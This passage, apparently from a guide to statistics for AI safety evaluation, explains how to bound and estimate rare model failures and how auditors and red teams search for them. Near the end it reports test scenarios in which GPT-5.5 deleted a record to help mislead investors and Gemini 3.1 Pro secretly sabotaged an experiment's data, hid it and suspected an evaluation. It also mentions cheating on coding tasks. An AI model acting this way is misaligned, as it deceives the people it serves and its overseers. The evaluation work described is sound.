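The approximation works because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call it the *rule of three*, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 1,000 clean cases, the 95% upper limit is 0.3%, or 3,000 leaks a month. (The exact two-sided interval gives 0.37%.)

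The limit is an upper bound rather than an estimate, and the true rate may well be zero. The limit falls only in inverse proportion to the number of cases, so lowering it to 10 leaks a month would take about 300,000 cases without a leak. One leak in those 300,000 cases would raise the limit to about 16 a month.

Testing requires far fewer cases when a failure can occur only in a small group that the company can identify. If the assistant can wrongly help a thief only in the 1,000 severe conversations a month, 200 severe cases with no failures give an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate there, or 15 conversations a month. This bound doesn't cover severe conversations that the classifier misses.

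*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, estimated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove themselves as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

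Estimating the death rate takes far longer than setting a limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate within 20% of the true rate, with 95% confidence, would require $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015. A few million miles were enough to study crashes of any kind, but not deaths.

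Estimating a failure rate within 20% takes 96 failures, whatever the type of failure. If the payments assistant leaks details in 1 of 100,000 conversations, the company would have to grade 9.6 million conversations, nearly ten months of its entire traffic, to collect about 96 leaks.

### How common must a new failure be before an audit finds it?

The rule of three assumes that evaluators know what to look for. Williams and colleagues also wanted to cover kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. Before looking at GPT-5.4's real traffic, they registered the hypothesis that it contained no new kind of misalignment above a certain rate, which they calculated from what an audit could detect.

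They had about 700,000 turns. They assumed that the audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. To keep the total chance of missing any of them at 5%, each could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The threshold is therefore the smallest rate $\theta$ for which

$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(700{,}000,\theta) < 10] \le \frac{0.05}{10}.$$

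The rate is about 2.86 per 100,000 turns. At that rate, we would expect 20 sightings, with a 0.5% chance of nine or fewer. The audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour, which fits the hypothesis.

For a single known failure, the rule of three gives a threshold of 0.43 per 100,000. Requiring ten sightings and allowing for ten kinds of failure makes the threshold nearly seven times as high. Detection quickly becomes unreliable below that threshold. A failure at 2 per 100,000 has about an 89% chance of appearing at least ten times, but one at 1 per 100,000 has only a 17% chance. A failure at the threshold would occur about 143 times in the payments assistant's five million turns a month.

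The calculation's weakest assumption is that ten sightings are always enough. The audit's only test, on calculator hacking, gives little support for it. If the audit needed 50 sightings to detect a pattern, the threshold would rise to about 10 per 100,000. A subtle failure, such as slightly biased advice, might take many more sightings to detect.

### What a clean test is worth as evidence

An upper limit says which rates are still plausible, but a company deciding whether to release a model may want to know how far a clean result should change its mind. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio. Suppose the failure rate is either $p$ or some lower rate $rp$, where $r$ is less than 1. After $n$ clean trials, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by

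$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n.$$

Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. If the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% chance after seeing 520 replies with no failures. This is only partly because the rates are similar. If the alternative were a model that never failed, $\Lambda_0$ would be 0.59, and the chance of the higher rate would still be 37%.

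The same 520 clean replies are strong evidence about more common failures. If the possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, $\Lambda_0$ is about 0.07, and a 50% probability of the higher rate falls to 7%. One failure in the 520 would still favour the lower rate, because we would expect about five failures at 1%. With the lower pair of rates, one failure would favour the higher rate and be stronger evidence than a clean result.

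The table gives the number of clean trials Kaur calculates for different standards of evidence. The first, third and fourth rows compare each rate with half that rate.

| Standard | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the higher rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Less than a 5% chance of a clean result at this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
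| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The amount of evidence needed before release depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If releasing a bad model would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the two failure rates seem equally likely at first, the odds of the higher rate should fall to 1 to 100 before release.

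Kaur concludes that no affordable benchmark can halve the odds when the failure rate is below about 1.4 per 100,000. This figure assumes that evaluators can afford at most 100,000 independent trials, but OpenAI has already graded seven times as many turns. With 700,000 trials, the boundary would be about 0.2 per 100,000. The boundary therefore depends on the budget, and a larger budget lowers it only in proportion.

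A test that separates dangerous models from acceptable ones more sharply can provide more evidence per trial. Suppose a skilled team finds a serious failure in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful attempt by that team cuts the odds that the model is dangerous ninefold. The same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, an unsuccessful attempt would cut the odds by only a third. Kaur chose these success rates as illustrations and says that laboratories almost never report real ones. The team's whole attempt counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones.

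### When the trials aren't independent

These calculations treat 520 prompts as 520 independent trials. But benchmark makers often write many prompts from the same template, and a model that refuses one version is more likely to refuse the others. Suppose the prompts come in families of ten and the correlation within a family is 0.1. The design effect is then 1.9, so the 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones. Observing no failures would then cut the odds of a 1% failure rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 4, instead of 14.

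Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the formula is only a rough method, and prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure rate. With the same correlation, that model gives a factor of about 6. The size of the loss differs between the two methods, but under both, a sample with no failures is much weaker evidence than it seems.

In the worst case, the model responds identically to every version of a template. If the 520 prompts came from 20 templates, they would count as only 20 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be 14% instead of 0.6%.

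Generating several replies to each prompt causes a similar problem. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic reported harmful output for 4 of 328 prompts, but it had sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. The number could be anywhere from 4 to 20, so the failure rate per reply, which is the rate that matters to users, could be between 0.24% and 1.2%.

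### How false alarms hide rare failures

So far, we have assumed a perfect grader. Suppose instead that a failure occurs in 3 of every 100,000 turns and that the grader catches every one, but also wrongly flags 0.1% of good turns. In 700,000 turns, there are about 21 real failures and 700 false alarms. The measured rate is 103 per 100,000, and only 3% of the flagged turns are real failures. The number of false alarms typically varies by about 26 by chance, so the number of real failures could double without clearly changing the total number of flags.

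Pinterest has this problem when it measures how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system in which a language model labels a new sample every day. If the true rate is $\theta$, the model catches a share $r$ of violations, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of acceptable content, the measured rate is

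$$r\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

As $\theta$ approaches zero, the measured rate approaches the false-alarm rate $f$ instead of zero, and grading more cases doesn't lower this floor. Missed violations matter less than false alarms when content is rare, since missing 10% of violations lowers the estimate by only 10%. Pinterest therefore writes its model's instructions mainly to prevent false alarms, while requiring the model to catch enough violations.

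In theory, we can correct the measured rate for false alarms with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which the payments company used earlier to estimate its share of severe conversations. The correction subtracts $f$ from the measured rate and divides the result by $r-f$. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, evaluators estimate $r$ and $f$ by comparing the grader's verdicts with human labels on a separate set of cases.

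For failures this rare, the correction is even more sensitive to errors in $f$ than it was for severe conversations. In the example with 21 real failures, the true rate is 3 per 100,000. A company that believes $f$ is 0.09% instead of 0.1% gets 13 per 100,000, and one that believes it is 0.11% gets a negative rate. Measuring $f$ to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 380,000 hand-checked good turns, and the corrected rate would still be uncertain by about 10 per 100,000. The correction also becomes unstable when the grader can barely tell failures from good replies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that $r-f$ is then small, and dividing by it can make the interval much wider.

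Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected rate and, as a rule of thumb, apply the correction once $f$ reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For a failure that occurs 3 times in 100,000 turns, that threshold is about 3 false alarms per million turns. They also estimate $r$ and $f$ on content sampled the same way as the rest, because a conveniently chosen set may be easier or harder to label.

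When a grader flags no failures, the correction has nothing to adjust. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders for agents that handle transactions, found that one grader missed about four in five kinds of failure. It argues that a measured rate of zero can't put an upper limit on the true rate without human checks. If such checks showed that a grader caught 20% of individual failures, 1,000 turns without a flag would give an upper limit of 1.5%, rather than the usual 0.3%.

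As with the severity tags, people can check the flagged turns, since there are only 721. But a reviewer who mistook 2% of the 700 false alarms for failures would still add 14 to the count of 21 real ones.

Some graders have false-alarm rates far below the 0.1% in this example. OpenAI's self-harm grader flagged only 3.7 of every 100,000 turns from GPT-5.4, so even if every flag was wrong, its false-alarm rate on that traffic was about 0.004%. But we can't tell from the flag rate how many flags were right or how many failures the grader missed.

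### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Even a perfect grader can't count failures that don't appear in the sample. A language model's replies are partly random, so a query that gets a safe reply once may get a dangerous one the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this randomness to learn more from tests without failures. They estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and then look at how fast the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows.

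They convert the elicitation probability $p_i$ of each query into a score:

$$\psi_i=-\ln(-\ln p_i).$$

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, then for high scores $\ln S(\psi)$ is roughly $a\psi+b$. Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ then gives the score to expect from the riskiest of $n$ queries, and from it the probability:

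$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

Suppose the payments company tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest 1% each cause a leak at least 0.01% of the time, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 0.1% of the time. Between these two thresholds, $-\ln p$ falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. The method assumes that it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast leak probability for the riskiest query is then about 0.6% among 10,000 queries, 2% among 100,000 and 5% among a million.

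Small probabilities can also add up when no single query is especially risky. If each of a million conversations has a one-in-a-million chance of a leak, there is a 63% chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance of any failure across a whole deployment:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

They tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their tests of the riskiest query, 72% were that close, but some missed by so much that the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

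In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues saved computing time by measuring the probability of one particular harmful text instead of how often the model gave a harmful answer. That probability leaves out every other wording of the same answer. In a smaller experiment with actual replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they correctly forecast in 75% of cases whether the riskiest query would get a harmful reply more than half of the time.

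Fitting a line to only ten scores makes a forecast sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. Jones and colleagues also never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because checking larger forecasts would have been too expensive. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but these experiments cannot confirm it.

### Sampling replies from a more failure-prone model

Jones and colleagues' method needs good estimates of very small probabilities, which take many samples to get by asking the same question repeatedly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that checking a single reply to each request can miss harmful behavior. They gave five small downloadable models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply, but 74.0%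 received at least one harmful reply when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

To estimate such probabilities with fewer replies, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They make an altered version of the model that fails much more often, sample replies from it, and then correct for the alteration. If the real model gives reply $x_i$ to query $c$ with probability $p(x_i\mid c)$, and the altered one gives it with probability $q(x_i\mid c)$, the estimate from $k$ replies is

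$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i\mid c)}{q(x_i\mid c)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the grader calls the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. This is the same idea as weighting oversampled severe conversations, except that the weights apply to replies instead of inputs.

Suppose the real payments model leaks details in 1 of 100,000 replies to some message, and the altered one leaks them in 1 of 10. About 50 of 500 replies from the altered model would then contain a leak. If each leaking reply is 10,000 times as likely under the altered model, each counts as 0.0001 of a failure. The estimated leak rate for the real model is $50\times0.0001/500$, or 1 in 100,000. With 500 replies from the real model, the company would have a 99.5% chance of seeing no leaks.

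Angell and colleagues matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary replies with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. The rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. A clean result on one wording is therefore weak evidence that the others are safe. The variation also suggests that models don't treat every version of a template identically, so the worst case of 20 independent trials is probably too pessimistic.

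Angell and colleagues also combined these estimates to predict how risky the riskiest query would be in a set they hadn't tested. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries with a probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries has a probability above $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because they had split the reworded requests at random, so nearly every request in the second set had other versions in the first.

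Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so outside evaluators can't use it on a model they can reach only through an API. It also doesn't lower the floor set by false alarms, because the formula estimates how often the grader would flag the real model's replies, whether or not the flags are right. In the payments example, an ordinary harmless reply is usually more likely under the real model than under the altered one, which gives it an importance weight above 1. If the grader wrongly flags one such reply among the 500, the estimate rises by at least 0.2 percentage points, which is 200 times the true rate.

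### Moving effort while the model is writing

Importance sampling can also miss failures that the altered model rarely produces. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unaltered. It starts many replies to the same prompt, pauses them at several points, and spends more computation on those that seem to be heading towards a failure.

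1. Start $N$ replies, each with a weight of $1/N$.
2. Let the real model extend each reply up to the next checkpoint.
3. Group the unfinished replies by how they seem likely to end, using the grader's score or signals from inside the model.
4. Give each group about the same number of places. Fill them by drawing replies from the group at random, in proportion to their weights, so that some replies get several copies and others disappear.
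5. Divide the group's total weight equally among its new members.
6. Repeat until the replies are finished, then add up the weights of those that failed.

Suppose the payments company starts 100 replies, each with a weight of 0.01. At a checkpoint, 96 look ordinary and 4 have begun to discuss another customer's account. The company continues with 50 replies of each kind, giving each ordinary one a weight of $0.96/50=0.0192$ and each worrying one a weight of $0.04/50=0.0008$. If five of the worrying replies end in a leak and none of the others do, the estimated leak rate is $5\times0.0008=0.4\%$. The company has five leaks to study, whereas 100 replies sampled without this method would probably contain none.

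Liu and colleagues prove that the method is right on average however it groups the replies, but a poor grouping makes individual estimates very noisy. They tested several groupings on a tiny story-writing model that produced a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. With the best grouping, each sample was worth 2.16 ordinary samples. Grouping replies only by the grader's score did worse than ordinary sampling, with each sample worth 0.38 ordinary samples, and random grouping lowered that to 0.18.

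Even with the best grouping, an estimate from one run of 14,336 replies was unreliable, because the standard deviation between runs was about 1.6 times the rate being measured. The reference rate was also uncertain, since about a million ordinary replies had produced only 13 toxic stories.

In the same experiment, Angell and colleagues' method gave estimates that varied more than those from ordinary sampling would have, whereas in their own tests it gave a 10- to 20-fold saving. This suggests that the savings depend heavily on the setting, but it doesn't refute the earlier result, because the models and tasks were different and Liu and colleagues ran the comparison for their own paper. On harmful requests to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the best version of weighted ensemble sampling had average errors of 14% to 26% in three categories, while importance sampling had errors of 31%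 to 129%.

Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic and reused the replies they already had. At the lowest threshold, importance sampling underestimated the new rate by 58%, because its altered model had concentrated on the original kind of failure. The versions of weighted ensemble sampling that used the model's internal signals were off by 1% to 2%. The payments company might benefit from this if it later decided that revealing a customer's first name was also a leak. But those versions, like importance sampling, need access to the model's internals.

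### Failures in inputs that nobody sampled

Importance sampling and weighted ensemble sampling estimate the chance of failure for one prompt at a time. To estimate a monthly rate, the company would have to average the results over a random sample of conversations. The accuracy of that average depends on how failures are distributed across conversations. If every conversation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a leak, any sample of conversations is enough to estimate the rate. If instead 1 conversation in 10,000 always causes a leak and the rest never do, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such conversation, and sampling more replies to those 1,000 won't reveal the leak.

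Generating 500 replies to each of 1,000 conversations takes 500,000 replies. With the same number of replies, the company could test 500,000 different conversations once each and, at a leak rate of 1 in 10,000, expect about 50 leaks. The two methods are therefore most useful for much rarer failures, or for a few very important conversations, such as the severe ones.

Jones and colleagues forecast how a model will behave on untested queries, but they assume that these come from the same distribution as the tested ones. That assumption fails when customers find new uses or attackers adapt. Williams and colleagues see the same limit in their simulations. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and weighting the results to correct for it, but warn that this won't help if a new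 model has abilities that old conversations don't bring out.

Kaur gives the general reason. A clean result on one distribution of inputs sets no limit on the failure rate under another, unless we assume something about how the two are related. Suppose a share $w$ of next month's conversations are of a kind that the evaluation never contained. If $u$ is the upper limit on the failure rate for the familiar kinds, the limit for all conversations is

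$$(1-w)u+w,$$

because the model might fail in every conversation of the new kind. If the payments company grades 700,000 text conversations and finds no leaks, $u$ is about 0.0004%. But if 1% of next month's customers send photographs of bank letters, the limit for the whole month is just over 1%, or about 10,000 leaks. Another million text conversations would barely change it, whereas 300 conversations with photographs and no leaks would lower it to about 0.01%.

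## Searching for dangerous situations that random sampling misses

Testing 300 conversations with photographs would tell the payments company a lot about photographs, but only if somebody has already realised that photographs might cause trouble. A search can find such situations before anyone has thought of them. It concentrates on places where failures seem likely, so it can reveal in a day what random sampling might not reveal in a year. For the same reason, its results can't be used to estimate the failure rate.

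### Working back from harm

*Hazard analysis* takes the least compute of any search because it doesn't involve running the model. People start with a harm and work back to the situations that could cause it. One influential method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) traces it to Nancy Leveson's view that most accidents in complex software systems start with unsafe interactions and poor control, rather than with a broken part. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to those losses, the actions that could create the hazards, and finally the constraints that would prevent those actions.

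For the payments company, one loss is a customer's savings going to a thief. In STPA, an action can be unsafe in four ways.

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The system takes it when it shouldn't | The assistant raises a transfer limit while a stranger on the phone is instructing the customer |
| The system fails to take it | The assistant doesn't freeze an account after the customer reports a theft |
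| The timing or order is wrong | The assistant raises the limit before the identity check finishes |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | A temporary increase stays in force for months |

Each row is a source of test cases, even if nothing like them has appeared in the log. A grader who reads only replies could not find the last problem, because the reply that granted the temporary increase may have been correct.

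Car makers face a similar task. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as when a system can't correctly perceive its surroundings. The standard defines *triggering conditions* as the specific conditions that set off a hazard. In an example from *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a car fails to detect an object because of bad weather or because the object looks unusual. Triggering conditions often combine to cause a hazard. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), engineers first define the conditions in which the system is meant to drive, then identify triggering conditions, and then write concrete test scenarios.

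The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them, and a search is meant to move scenarios from one group to another. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes this for a program that generates layouts to test navigation software in simulation. A layout that makes the software cross a safety boundary was unknown and unsafe before the test. It becomes known and unsafe once engineers record it, and known and safe after they have fixed the problem and shown that the remaining risk is acceptable.

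Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) point out in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the number of unsafe scenarios isn't a measure of risk, since severity and frequency matter too, and that triggering conditions generally aren't independent of the scenarios in which they do damage. Suppose thieves are directing 500 of the payments company's customers each month, and 1% of all customers ask for a higher limit. If the two were unrelated, only five conversations a month would involve both. But thieves tell people to raise their limits. If 40% of the 500 do so, there are 200 such conversations, forty times as many.

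Hazard analysis finds only what the analysts can imagine, and it takes a lot of skilled labour. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* treats the effort STPA requires, rather than its value, as the main constraint. A language model can do some of the work, but the model is another system with its own hazards. The same paper applied STPA to an AI hazard-analysis tool and found, for example, that the tool could email a report while errors were still unresolved.

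### Covering combinations of conditions

A company that has listed its triggering conditions still has to decide which ones to test together. Six tags with five values each can combine in $5^6 = 15{,}625$ ways, but 25 well-chosen cases can include every pair of values from any two tags.

To build the set, number each tag's values from 0 to 4. Then write one case for every choice of two numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 4, which makes 25 cases, and give its six tags the values

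$$a,\quad b,\quad a+b,\quad a+2b,\quad a+3b,\quad a+4b,$$

keeping only the remainder after dividing by 5. With $a=1$ and $b=3$, for instance, the tags take the values 1, 3, 4, 2, 0 and 3. If we know the values of any two tags, we can solve for $a$ and $b$, and there is always exactly one solution. Every pair of values therefore appears in exactly one case. No smaller set could work, since two tags alone have 25 pairs of values.

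Software testers use sets like this because many bugs need only one or two particular settings, but a language model's failure can depend on three. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that a question about future technology was far more likely to get an answer about AI ruling over people if it was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. The 25 cases include only 500 of the 2,500 possible combinations of three values, so they have an 80% chance of missing a failure that needs one particular combination. Covering every combination of three takes 125 cases.

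One reply to each case may not be enough either. If a dangerous pair of conditions causes a failure in 10% of replies, one reply to the relevant case has a 90% chance of missing it. With 20 replies to each of the 25 cases, or 500 in all, the chance of missing it falls to 12%. Angell and colleagues reworded harmful requests and found that wording matters too. No set of tags can cover every wording.

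Another approach is to estimate how much each condition contributes to failures. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues varied 12 features of a model's environment and used regression to estimate their effects on unsanctioned behaviour. This can reveal a condition that makes failures slightly more common everywhere, which a single case for each pair would rarely show. But a regression that estimates only separate effects would miss a failure that requires three conditions at once. The researchers also guarded against circular analysis, which is choosing a setting because it gave a striking result and then counting that same result as evidence.

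A company can also check an existing dataset for missing combinations. Sharma and colleagues scored question sets on how evenly they covered the combinations of a question's purpose, whether it needed several documents, and whether it needed several steps. A perfectly even set would score 1. The existing sets scored 0.35 to 0.70, and CoverSynth's scored 0.77 to 0.91. A set can have the right number of cases for each tag and still score low.

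### Clustering logs

Pairwise sets can only combine conditions that somebody has thought to tag. To find others, a company can group its conversations by similarity. Anthropic's system for this, Clio, has a language model describe each conversation's topic or task. Software converts the descriptions into numbers and groups the similar ones, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen broad subjects and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

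Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 real conversations cost about $49. At that price, the payments company could cluster a month of traffic for roughly $490.

Clio found patterns that nobody could see in a single conversation. In one large group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Anthropic also ran Clio after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, because staff knew they couldn't anticipate every risk of the new feature.

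Clustering can also show where a system performs badly. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged each group of conversations with how concerning another model rated them. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the groups where they disagreed were useful for finding classifier errors. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and they wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures. The payments company could similarly look for groups of conversations in which its assistant fails unusually often.

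This is called *slice discovery*, and it raises false alarms just as checking many tagged slices does. Suppose the company grades 10,000 conversations and sorts them into 200 groups of 50. Even if the assistant fails in exactly 2% of every kind of conversation, three or four groups will probably show a failure rate of 8% or more by chance. Here too, the company should check any suspicious group on new conversations. Automatic methods also miss real weaknesses. In *Domino* (2022), Eyuboglu and colleagues tested their slice-discovery method on images and medical signals with 1,235 known weak slices, and it identified 36% of them.

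Clio finds patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say that it isn't useful for a single case of extreme misuse. It also can't prove that something is absent.

Complaints and incident reports can reveal individual events. ISO 21448 calls for monitoring after release, and Reichenbächer and colleagues describe equipment that could record when a car made an emergency manoeuvre or a driver unexpectedly took over. The payments company could look for similar moments, such as when a customer demands a human, staff reverse a transfer, or someone reports fraud soon after talking to the assistant. Reading the conversations that led up to these events would reveal failures that had looked harmless in the conversation. It wouldn't reveal harms that customers never noticed, or those they blamed on themselves.

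### Red teams and automated searches

All these sources describe past events or what analysts can imagine happening. A *red team* instead tries to make the model fail. Its members may know things that a log lacks, such as how fraudsters gain people's trust, and they can change their approach after each reply. But one practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) called the work "a very hard exploration problem", because any combination of text could be a prompt.

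Researchers have therefore started to automate the search. In June 2025, the non-profit research lab Transluce published *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the lab used reinforcement learning to train models to write realistic prompts, rewarding them when a prompt brought out a specified behaviour. It also proposed a way to put a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses show that behaviour.

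A year later, Transluce released *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour that such searches found in six models anyone can download. One search method gradually altered prompts using information from inside the model, and the other generated and tested prompts in bulk. The behaviours ranged from odd, such as replying in Russian to an English question about ethics, to dangerous, such as encouraging a user to end his life to save his family money. All the prompts were single messages, so the catalogue misses failures that build up over a long conversation.

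Automated searches are good at finding cases that a badly written definition misclassifies. In Chowdhury and colleagues' search, the grader for self-harm at first counted advice to put ice on one's skin as harmful. They had people label the transcripts the search found, used a language model to revise the grading instructions wherever the grader disagreed with the labels, and repeated this until the verdicts matched consistently. They then generated many new replies to measure how often each behaviour occurred, and found rates from 1% to nearly 100%. Measuring the rate matters because a search stops when it succeeds, and a single success may be a fluke.

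Rahn and colleagues searched for categories of question rather than single prompts, because a strange prompt may be unlikely to come up again. One model proposes a category, such as questions in Chinese about family roles. A second writes realistic questions that fit it, the model under test answers them, and a third scores the answers. The search then builds on the categories with the worst scores. It also filters out questions that openly ask for bad behaviour. They tested seven models against 12 principles, such as not encouraging illegal behaviour. For the same number of questions, their two search methods found categories with worse scores than random sampling did in every setting they tried.

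A search can also target behaviours that training introduced. The interpretability company Goodfire compares a model's next-word predictions before and after its final training and exaggerates the difference, which makes rare new behaviours common enough to notice. Like the altered models used in importance sampling, the exaggerated model shows what could go wrong, but its failure rate isn't the real model's.

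### Auditors that invent whole scenarios

Single messages can't test an agent that reads files and takes actions over several hours, so Anthropic built Petri, which uses three models. An *auditor* invents a scenario and simulates everything in it, including the user, the tools and their results (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026, *Audit tools of the trade*). The *target* is the model under test, and a *judge* reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour.

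*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers used Petri to look for serious failures in models from six companies, then read the transcripts themselves. In one fictional scenario, GPT-5.5 had already helped a startup founder mislead investors. When he asked it to tidy a spreadsheet, it removed a line recording a $35,000 transfer to his own account. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at an AI company, secretly replaced some of the experiment's data with zeros, and reported that everything had gone normally.

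Lynch and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid the interference in 11 (55%, with a 95% interval of about 34% to 74%). The researchers had developed the scenario partly by testing it on that model, and another model might behave just as badly in a scenario designed for it. Gemini also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. The results show that the behaviour recurs, but they can't be used to rank the models or estimate how often it happens outside the simulation.

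A related Anthropic tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), is meant to measure one behaviour rather than explore. It takes a researcher's description of the behaviour, generates many scenarios that could bring it out, runs them and judges the results. Its scores correlated strongly with the researchers' own labels. But it reports how often the behaviour occurs in scenarios it generated, not in real conversations.

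Small changes to the auditor's instructions can also greatly change the result. Slater and colleagues tested four pairs of auditor and target, with about 20 runs for each setting, and scored the behaviour from 1 to 10. When they gave the auditor records of the target's past behaviour on a related benchmark, scores for cheating on coding tasks rose in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. A paragraph describing the benchmark produced most of this increase even without the records.

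When the auditor instead had a real codebase to make its scenarios more believable, the score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The original scenarios may have made cheating unnaturally tempting, or the codebase may have left the auditor less room to be inventive. Either way, a low score may mean that the auditor performed poorly.

### How realistic the scenarios are

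A realistic scenario is more useful than a contrived one because it is more likely to happen and less likely to look like a test. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), people reviewed scenarios from Bloom, Petri and human writers before including them, and 100 raters then rated the finished scenarios' realism 4.10 out of 5 on average. That is encouraging, but the review had already removed the least realistic scenarios, and a realism rating doesn't show whether someone could tell the scenarios from real use.

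Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, compared the realism of audits that continue real coding sessions with that of scenarios Petri built from scratch. They cut real sessions off partway and had the auditor continue them towards a chosen situation. A judge then saw each audit next to other real sessions and picked the more realistic one. It picked the continued sessions 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original real sessions and 29% for the scenarios built from scratch. The continued sessions came from just ten originals, so the comparison is small.

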